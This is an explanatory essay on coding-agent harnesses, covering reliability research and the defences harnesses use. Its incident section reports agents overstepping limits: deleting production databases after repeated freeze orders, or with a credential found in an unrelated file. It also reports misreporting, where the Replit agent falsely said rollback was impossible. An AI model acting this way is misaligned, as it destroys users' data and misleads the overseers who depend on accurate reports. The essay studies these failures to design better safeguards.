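Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate. Without a plan, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 28% with one. The two strongest models kept going without a plan. For them, planning mostly reduced repeated checking after the fix, which lowered the cost by about 30% with little change in success rate.

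The smallest model also needed the full set of tools. With only a command line, it often called tools that were no longer available, presumably because it had learned those calls in training. The largest Nemotron did better with the command line alone and cost less than half as much to run, because it could combine several operations in one command.

Mistral's model is an exception to this pattern. With the full tools, it was about as strong as the largest Nemotron, but it lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified when it had only a command line. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line, its score rose from 37% to 44%, though the difference isn't significant on 89 tasks. Overall strength is therefore a poor guide to which tools a model needs. What it was trained on seems to matter too. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained further on records from one harness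 lost as much as 29 points in another.

None of these four models is among today's strongest, and Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting. Liu and Han give one comparison with a stronger model. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code normally solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It solved 36 and 37 in two runs without its file-editing tools, and 34 without the command line, when it couldn't run any tests.

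These results support the quality view's claim that some parts of a harness make up for weaknesses in the model, and that developers can remove them as models improve. They support this claim only for finishing benchmark tasks. Even when a strong model doesn't need a plan to fix a bug, the plan may still help a person follow what the agent is doing.

### A growing harness with the same score

Updates to a harness do not always help agents solve more issues. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness from Alibaba, using the same model for each. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The researchers found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

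Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain. Each run also had a ten-minute limit, so a later release that made more calls may have run out of time more often. Still, Liu and Han saw something similar when they ran Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks at 44% of the cost of the newer version. Much of the saving came from the old version leaving the model's extended reasoning off by default.

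Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that harness releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve somewhat more tasks, at a higher cost. Changes to context management and to the part that communicates with the model were the most likely to coincide with worse results. In every such case that they describe in detail, the release had passed the project's own automated checks, which test whether the harness's code works, not how well the agent performs.

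Harnesses differ in cost, although this too depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many they solved. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Sending less text at each step doesn't guarantee a lower total cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and was slightly more expensive.

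Cost can limit quality. A team with a fixed budget could spend the money saved by a cheaper harness on a stronger model or on several attempts at each task. A comparison that reports only the pass rate does not show this effect.

### What a disposable container hides

Most of these experiments run the agent in a disposable container, so damage from one attempt can't affect the next. This removes much of what worries people who think agents are limited more by unreliable actions than by poor code.

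The scores mostly leave out the effects of interruptions. Liu and Han don't count an attempt if an infrastructure fault ends it. In their harness comparison, Dan and colleagues rerun such an attempt once unless it has already passed. Both rules are fair to the model, but a crash halfway through the shop's migration is also an infrastructure fault, and what matters then is what the harness does next. A test that leaves out interrupted sessions can't measure the benefit of Claude Code's ability to resume them.

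In their main runs, Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes to the code and grade them in a fresh container, which also removes any lasting damage the agent did outside the code. Some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one, and Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes edited the store of downloaded packages directly. Since the fresh container didn't include those changes, the patches failed and the agents scored zero. On a developer's own computer, the altered packages would have stayed, and other projects could have used them.

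A pass rate also doesn't measure how well a harness prevents harmful actions. An approval prompt or a tighter sandbox may prevent a disaster, but when the agent runs in a container with nothing valuable in it, these controls can only leave the score unchanged or slow the agent down. Claude Code's many such controls therefore give it no scoring advantage over mini-SWE-agent.

Suppose two harnesses each solve 83% of tasks, but one also leads the agent to delete a database once in every thousand runs. In a test with 445 tasks, no deletion would occur 64% of the time (0.999^445). If one did occur and made the agent fail that task, the harness's score would drop by 0.2 points, far less than it might change in a rerun.

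## Do agents become reliable as models improve?

If every stronger model also made fewer slips while carrying out a task, the quality view and the execution view would lead to the same advice, to use the strongest model available. The execution view adds something only if a model can get better at solving problems while staying about as erratic as before. We can't tell which is the case from a single benchmark score.

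In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed field names and date formats in the tools, and injected tool faults with 20% probability. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work.

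They used these tests to score agents on four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing each time, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

Neither benchmark tests coding. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench, the customer-service simulation from Yao and colleagues, was cut to 26 airline tasks after an earlier study found errors in the other 24. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, and tests with Claude Code and Codex are still to come. The results show how the underlying models behave, but a coding agent that can run good tests might do better.

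### Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time

The consistency of results on one task is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Imagine an agent that always solves three tasks out of five and never solves the other two. It has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. A second agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task also has an accuracy of 60%, but its consistency is 0.04. A developer can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent. With the second, every task is a gamble. (An agent that succeeded by the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average, since five tosses can't split evenly and often come out four to one or five to none.)

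Consistency was low for all 15 models. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little over 24 months of releases. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more from run to run. But the flat consistency score could also result from how consistency is calculated. Suppose an old model always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the rest. A new model still solves the first five every time and solves each of the others in three runs out of five. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, while consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.52. The new model is at least as good on every task, although the developer can no longer tell in advance which attempts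 will work. So a flat consistency score doesn't prove that stronger models are erratic on tasks that weaker ones had already mastered. Testing that would require following those tasks from one generation of models to the next.

The researchers also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept this only for a model that never fails, which would have to be consistent. They expect models to keep failing some benchmark tasks, because people keep writing harder benchmarks. But the online shop's refund patches don't get harder every year, so an agent could become reliable at them even if its successors were still inconsistent on the hardest benchmarks of their time. For a fixed kind of work, then, both sides may well agree that enough capability brings reliability.

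### Failing tools and reworded requests

Most of the models did nearly as well with faulty tools as with working ones. This counts against one part of the execution view, because it suggests models can often handle a timeout or malformed response without elaborate recovery code in the harness.

The injected faults were an easy kind, though, because they affected the agent's tools and left the harness running. In the shop's migration, the harness crashed, and the next agent caused the damage by responding to an error message in a way that looked sensible.

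Rewording an instruction caused agents more trouble than breaking a tool. The newest models handled rewording only modestly better, and sensitivity to phrasing still varied a lot between models. If coding agents behave the same way, two developers who describe the same refund bug in different words may get patches of different quality, and better recovery code would not help with that.

Recent models are better calibrated than older ones, meaning that when they say they are 80% sure, they tend to be right about 80% of the time. But an agent that is right 80% of the time could report 80% confidence in every change and be perfectly calibrated, without helping a reviewer find the wrong ones. The reviewer needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in correct work than in incorrect work. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their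 predecessors.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench the most frequent violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. These results rely on a language model's judgment, and 26 tasks is a small sample for estimating rare events. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would make an agent look too safe if it behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

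### A thousand steps

The arithmetic of long tasks is unforgiving even for an agent far better than the one that got 95% of its steps right. At 99.9% per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, points out that 99.9% is already far better than most development teams have ever managed. A formula in Codemanship's Blog's *Agentic Horizons*, his preceding post, adds the effect of checking:

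R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P).

Here C is the chance that the model gets a step right, P is the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads, and R is the reliability of the step with the check in place. If the agent also repairs whatever the check catches, and nine errors in ten are caught, then R is 99.99% and

0.9999^1000 ≈ 90%.

As in the earlier calculation, a better model could replace the checks. One that made a tenth as many errors would reach 90% without them.

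But combining a better model with better checks doesn't always add their gains together. Suppose nine tenths of the model's errors are crashes and failed tests, which the checks catch, and one tenth are misunderstandings, which they miss. A new model that makes none of the first kind but just as many of the second has a C of 99.99%. Its P is zero, because the checks miss all the remaining errors. R is therefore unchanged, and the team has paid for a better model but completes no more long tasks than before. To improve R, the new model has to make fewer of the errors that the checks miss.

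Adding more checkers runs into a related problem, which is that checkers built on the same model may miss the same errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Multiplying such checkers' separate error rates therefore underestimates how many errors they would miss together. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently, but more if they tended to fail together.

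Gorman thinks getting from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that getting from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again. He concludes that at some point longer unattended runs will cost more to check than they bring in, and that runs should be short enough to keep a person involved. He bases this on experience with high-integrity software, not on data about agents.

### A half-life for agents

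METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to how long the task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, and that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

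Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

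The model predicts every other horizon from the first. The 80% horizon should be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord saw a constant failure rate as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, it would help the execution view, since recovery is something a harness can assist.

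Beyond 99%, each additional nine of required reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that if horizons keep doubling every seven months, each nine would take about two more years. This resembles Gorman's rule that every nine is as hard as the last, but it looks much less like a hard limit, because equally hard steps take equal time on a steady exponential trend. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon was growing as fast as the 50% horizon, doubling every 213 days compared with 212.

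In the first comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them, 0.25, was within the margin of error.

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the half-life model much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes under that model. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That was about the same as for older models, though the 50% horizon was a record. On its face, this is what the execution view would predict, since what the agent can sometimes do improved greatly while what it can do dependably hardly improved.

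### Why the prediction failed

One possibility is that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for lifetimes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into a task. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had lower failure rates throughout, but κ showed no link to model size. Hamilton takes this as a hint that scaling alone may not give agents the human ability to become less likely to fail as a task goes on, though he warns against concluding much from limited data.

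Ord found the analysis convincing and withdrew the claim of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But the new curve doesn't explain Opus 4.5's results either. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 predict an 80% horizon of 44 to 82 minutes, still well above the actual 27. The human value of κ predicts about 13 minutes. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to be more like a person, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate put it with the other agents.

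The puzzle shrinks if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks, however long they are, and has a constant failure rate on the other half, with a half-life of 37 minutes. Its overall success rate is then

27 minutes: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)^(27/37) ≈ 80%

289 minutes: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)^(289/37) ≈ 50%.

These are METR's two figures for Opus 4.5, and the failure rate never changes during any task. The example is unrealistic, because no agent succeeds on half of all tasks of unlimited length, but it shows that a wide gap between the two horizons needn't mean the agent is erratic. The tasks that lower its success rate at half an hour may be ones it can't do.

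On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that all of an agent's runs at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A 50% time horizon therefore depends less on luck than it seems to, and more on which tasks the agent can do. This favours the view that code quality limits agents more than reliability does.

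Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a much larger improvement. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 is near the top of this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small error in the estimated success rate can change the horizon a lot. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timing from people who did the task.

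### Does an agent become more likely to fail as it works?

If agents fail mostly near the start, because they misunderstood the task, better judgement would help most. If they become more likely to fail as they go, because earlier mistakes accumulate in the files and the context window, the harness could help by saving good states and restarting from them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves alone can't reveal how the failure rate changes within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the falling rate that Hamilton found, even when the rate within every task is constant or rising. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is just as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of an equally difficult two-hour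 task. If it is more likely to succeed on both shorter runs, the second hour of the longer task must be riskier than the first.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found no sign of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results suggested that the rate rises on average. The evidence was weaker in METR's newer suite. Three of the five strong models that allowed the cleanest comparison showed the same pattern, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

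Zhao cites another analysis, which estimated how long a task can be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length for a 50% chance of succeeding in one attempt. With a constant failure rate, it would have been four times shorter.

Even the stronger results depend on the large assumption that a two-hour task is a one-hour task that goes on for longer. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so the data would look the same if two-hour tasks instead involved problems that are harder for an agent from the first minute. Zhao acknowledges this and proposes testing agents on shorter and longer versions of a single task.

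Some experiments already control the length of a task directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out one simple step after another. Larger models kept going correctly for more steps, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, and models made more errors when their history already contained their own errors. Earlier errors still had this effect on larger models, but not on models that reasoned before answering.

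Those models are old now and the task was artificial, but the result complicates both views. As the execution view says, models that knew exactly what to do still failed to execute it. But a change in how the model works removed one of these failures without a better harness.

### What METR's chart can still show

Time horizons have grown a great deal since Opus 4.5 and have become harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier uncertainty ranges. In March, it corrected a mistake in its fitting method.

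Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart ends with that model, so it doesn't cover Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

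The high-reliability horizons that matter most for unattended work are also the least certain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, where a single broken task could distort the result. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon doesn't solve this, because the estimate depends heavily on the curve chosen. For an agent with the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, Ord's constant rate predicts a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 predicts about 15 seconds. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar pace to the others, which is plausible, but a growth rate doesn't show how long they are now.

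### When people step in

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Records from real work are messier and so far make the agents look less reliable. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours.

That figure covers only successful tasks. Suppose agents finish 60 out of 100 tasks. If people stepped in on more than half of those 60, the agents completed fewer than 30 alone. A company that logged only whether each task was finished would see a 60% success rate and might think its agents could match it unsupervised overnight.

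Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart. He also says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on the chart predicted. He attributes this to benchmarks being weighted toward tidy tasks that a machine can score. METR partly agrees, having found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

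Staff also choose which tasks to give agents, and this could hide progress. They may give a new model tasks they wouldn't have given the old one, so the success rate can stay level while the agents improve.

None of these figures records why a person stepped in. Someone may have rejected a poor design, which is a failure of generation, or restarted a stalled run, which is a failure of execution. An intervention needn't indicate a failure at all if the agent had a question that only the person who set the task could answer. An agent that stopped to ask which database to use would be more trustworthy than one that guessed. If companies logged the reason for each intervention, they would soon know which kind becomes rarer as models improve.

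## Are harmful actions errors of judgement or of access?

Since July 2025, several agents have destroyed live data because they guessed wrongly which database they were connected to instead of asking, or because they acted against an instruction. Under the convention adopted earlier, these are execution failures because the harm came from what the agent did to a running system, but that classification doesn't settle how to prevent them. One could blame the model, because a competent engineer would never have run the command, or the set-up around it, because the agent should have had no way to run the command.

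### Four incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent from Replit, a browser-based service for writing and hosting programs. He had declared a code freeze, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* reports that he gave such instructions eleven times. The agent still deleted the production database, which held more than 1,200 records. It could do this because Replit didn't yet separate development and production databases automatically.

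The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback, including its effect on databases. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

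PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for an access token (a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request, which in nine seconds deleted the volume and the production database stored on it.

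The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, renters turned up and staff had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered all the data after Crane wrote his account, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's own version of events, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

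Amazon and its critics disagree about the third case. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed employees blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. People familiar with the matter said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. @IT reports that the task was to fix a minor bug. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes but had its operator's permissions, according to *Amazon's AI coding assistant Kiro caused 13-hour AWS outage in China*, an extract from The Verge on the aggregator FeedBagel.

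Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That explanation and the anonymous accounts of what Kiro did may both be true. Any tool could have used the excessive permissions, but few would have deleted a working environment to fix a small bug. The evidence about the agent's choice is thin, because Amazon's reply doesn't describe what Kiro did and the people who do describe it are anonymous. Amazon's remedy was to require a colleague's review before anyone gets production access.

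The last of the four happened in late July 2026. A developer gave Claude Opus 5 write access to a live database hosted by Supabase and let it repair the database's structure. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of a database structure. For such comparisons, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, which it wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, according to the tool's maker, also called Prisma. The agent had supplied the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma deleted all 22 tables (AI Incident Database, *Prisma*). The backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

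### Which remedy would have worked

| Incident | Better judgement | Narrower credentials | A restorable backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it, since the agent had clear orders | Would have prevented it, if development had no access to production | Existed and worked, though the agent denied it |
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it, if the agent had asked about the mismatch | Would have prevented it, if the token could only manage web domains | Existed, but only Railway could restore it |
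| Kiro | Would have prevented it, if the employees' account is right | Would have prevented it, on Amazon's own account | Might have shortened the outage |
| Supabase | Would have prevented it, if the agent had checked the address | Would have prevented it, if the agent could only read production | Saved part of the data |

Each deletion needed both a bad decision and the access to carry it out. Removing either would have prevented the deletion, so the incidents can't show that one was the real cause. They can still help in deciding where to focus prevention efforts.

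Access limits have a large advantage over a model's judgement because a company can test them. Someone at the online shop can try the staging password on the production database and see the connection fail, and it will fail for every agent, whatever the agent is trying to do. There is no comparable test of judgement, because even a thousand sensible decisions don't show what the agent will do the next time a credential doesn't match.

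But restricting credentials doesn't help when the task needs broad access. The shop's migration must eventually run in production, and whoever runs it needs an account that can change 40,000 orders. The Supabase agent could have made its comparison with read-only access, but the repair required write access, so for that step the developer depended on the agent's judgement and the backup.

The agents' explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong, and the commands, credentials and timing are better evidence. Crane calls the PocketOS agent's statement a confession, and SFist (2025) quotes the Replit agent as admitting that it "panicked". A model generates text like this after the event, in response to a question that already implies fault. The text isn't a record of what produced the action.

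### Instructions and permission rules

Telling an agent what not to do is the weakest way to limit its actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* distinguishes between instructions, permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, and says only the last three are enforced. It lists confusing these layers as the most common cause of loss of control.

An instruction changes what a model generates, and most of the time that is enough. It fails when the model gives it too little weight, when compaction drops it, or when its wording doesn't cover the case. The PocketOS agent afterwards quoted a rule that forbade destructive *Git* commands unless the user asked for them, but it had deleted the database with a web request. A sensible engineer would have seen that the rule's purpose applied even more strongly to a database, but applying a rule to cases it doesn't mention takes the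 same judgement that failed here. Repeating the rule doesn't change this, as Lemkin found.

Warnings from a tool have the same weakness because they are also just text. Prisma admits that some of its own warnings tell the reader which option to add in order to skip them, and an agent trying to make a command finish will often add it. In one case a request for a single new field ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed at production and nothing in the tool checked. (Prisma's article is also an argument for its newer products.)

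A permission rule is stronger because the harness applies it before the command runs, whatever the model generated. Barbaste and colleagues describe how eleven harnesses do this. In Codex, a rule names the beginning of a command and a decision. The shop might write:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["dropdb"], decision = "forbidden")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["psql"], decision = "prompt")
```

The first rule blocks a command that deletes a PostgreSQL database, and the second makes the harness ask before connecting to one. The rule's author can attach examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when it loads the file. But neither rule matches `python migrate.py --database production`, which could do just as much damage.

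Some harnesses do more to recognize a dangerous command. OpenCode parses each command and works out which files it would touch. If the user chooses "always allow" for one commit, OpenCode allows later commits but not every Git command. Hermes, another open-source agent, undoes common disguises, such as stray quotation marks, before it compares a command with 47 dangerous patterns. It blocks twelve worse ones, including erasing a whole disk, even when the user has turned approval off.

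All of these rules check the form of a command, which may not reveal what it will do. The Supabase command was called `diff`. The PocketOS request contained the word `volumeDelete`, but the agent sent it with a general program for web requests, so a rule against deleting volumes through Railway's command-line tool would have missed it. A rule that searched every command for that word would have caught it, but someone would have had to write that rule beforehand.

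Claude Code and Codex therefore add a second model that judges an action before it runs. In Codex, this model reviews commands that would otherwise need the user's approval, and Codex refuses the command if the reviewer times out or returns a malformed answer. A reviewing model can consider an action's consequences, which a pattern can't. But it could have stopped the Supabase command only if it had seen evidence that the address belonged to production. Adding a reviewer also means relying on a model's judgement again, although both models would have to misjudge the same action for a mistake to get through.

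### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox enforced by the operating system can block an action without interpreting the command behind it. On Linux, Codex makes the whole disk read-only except for chosen folders and cuts off the network. If a command tries to delete a file outside those folders, the operating system blocks the deletion, whether the command is `rm`, a Python script or a program the agent has just written.

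Sandboxing would have prevented some of the worst damage to developers' own computers. @IT describes a December 2025 case in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy up packages in an old repository, and the agent ran a recursive deletion on the entire home folder, including the user's stored passwords. A sandbox limited to the repository would have protected the rest of the folder.

A case from October 2026 is harder to classify. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports that Claude Code had completed ten of eleven repair jobs for a developer. For the last, it had to rebuild a test copy of his files. In this copy, 614 folders were junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead somewhere else. When the agent cleared the copy, the deletion followed the junctions into the live files and, in 103 seconds, removed 48,218 of them along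 with about 7,300 files that were meant to be deleted.

A permission rule that allowed deletions in the test folder would have allowed this one. A sandbox confined to that folder should have blocked it, because the operating system protects the real file regardless of the name that leads to it. But the agent had other repairs to make, and the developer might well have let it write to the live folder too. The deletion also damaged the local Git history. Codex keeps Git history read-only even inside a folder the agent is allowed to change. This protects old versions, but the agent then needs wider access to commit its own work.

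For PocketOS, the network restriction in Codex's sandbox would have mattered more than the file restriction. With a read-only disk, the agent could still have found the token in the unrelated file, but it couldn't have used the token without a network connection. Many tasks need the network, though, and a team that lets its agent deploy to Railway has to allow connections to Railway. The sandbox then can't distinguish a deployment from a deletion, because both use a permitted connection.

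Barbaste and colleagues find that harness makers disagree about whether to provide a sandbox at all.

| Harness | Isolation of the agent's commands | What decides whether a command runs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Built in | Written rules, a reviewing model, the user |
| Gemini CLI | Built in | One of four approval modes, each with its own rules |
| Claude Code | Optional | Written rules, a classifier, the user |
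| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Several risk checks, of which the most severe counts |
| mini-SWE-agent | Optional containers | Limits on cost and steps, optional confirmation |
| Hermes | Containers or remote machines, but none when it runs locally | Lists of forbidden and dangerous commands |
| OpenCode | None | Rules that allow most commands inside the project |
| Mistral Vibe | None | Rules for each tool, path and command |
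| Pi | None, except through extensions | Nothing built in |
| Aider | None | Interactive confirmation |
| OpenClaw | None | Access scopes, approval for some actions |

One reason some harnesses have no sandbox is the work involved, since each sandbox built for several operating systems has taken thousands of lines of code. The size of the harness alone doesn't explain the choice, because Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest in the study and neither has its own sandbox. Pi's developers argue that users would easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary, so it is more honest to have none and let users run the agent inside a separate machine. That is a fair warning about partial protection, but it leaves the risk with anyone who runs Pi without a separate machine.

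### Credentials the agent has and credentials it can find

A database or cloud service applies its own checks to every request, so a credential limits an agent even outside the local sandbox. If the shop's agent has a password for staging only, the database rejects its requests to change production, even if the agent has lost the instruction "staging only", misread the address, or written a program to get around the harness.

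This holds only if the agent can't reach another credential. PocketOS hadn't given its agent the token for the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens have no scopes, but Abdelwahab replies that they do. A customer can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment within a project, but the steps for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious, and this token had access to the whole account.

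The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. If the domains belonged to live services, even the narrowest of these tokens would have had to cover the production environment, and it could still have deleted the production volume unless it also excluded deletion. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not this database.

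Railway recommends that agents connect through a newer interface instead. The user logs in with a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access. The tokens expire quickly and are not stored on disk. The agent can use only a fixed set of tools, which limits the kinds of action it can take. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has granted access to that project.

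Harnesses can also hide credentials. Before each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY. The filter applies only to variables, so it wouldn't have hidden the token at PocketOS, which was saved in a file. It could also miss a variable holding a database address that contains a password, unless the variable's name is on a separate list of names to block.

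Lending an agent a person's credentials, as in Amazon's case, is a third way to give it too much access. An engineer may need broad permissions for emergencies and use them carefully twice a year, but an agent with the same role has those permissions even when it is fixing a minor bug.

For the migration, the shop could create a database account that can add columns and update orders but can't delete tables. This would prevent the most dramatic accidents, but not the rerun that multiplied 23,000 refund amounts by 100 a second time, because the rerun used the same permission as the correct run.

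### Making actions reversible

Some bad actions will get through, so the remaining protection is to make them possible to undo. This can be a snapshot of the data, a staged change that has no effect until someone applies it, or a delay between a request to delete and the deletion.

Delayed deletion can save data that a snapshot misses. If the shop takes a snapshot every midnight and an agent deletes the database at five in the afternoon, restoring the snapshot loses 17 hours of orders. With a delayed deletion, the database is still there and the shop loses only the time it was offline. But a delay helps only with deletions. After the faulty conversion of refunds, the shop would need an earlier copy of the amounts, and restoring the whole database would also discard the genuine orders placed since that copy was made.

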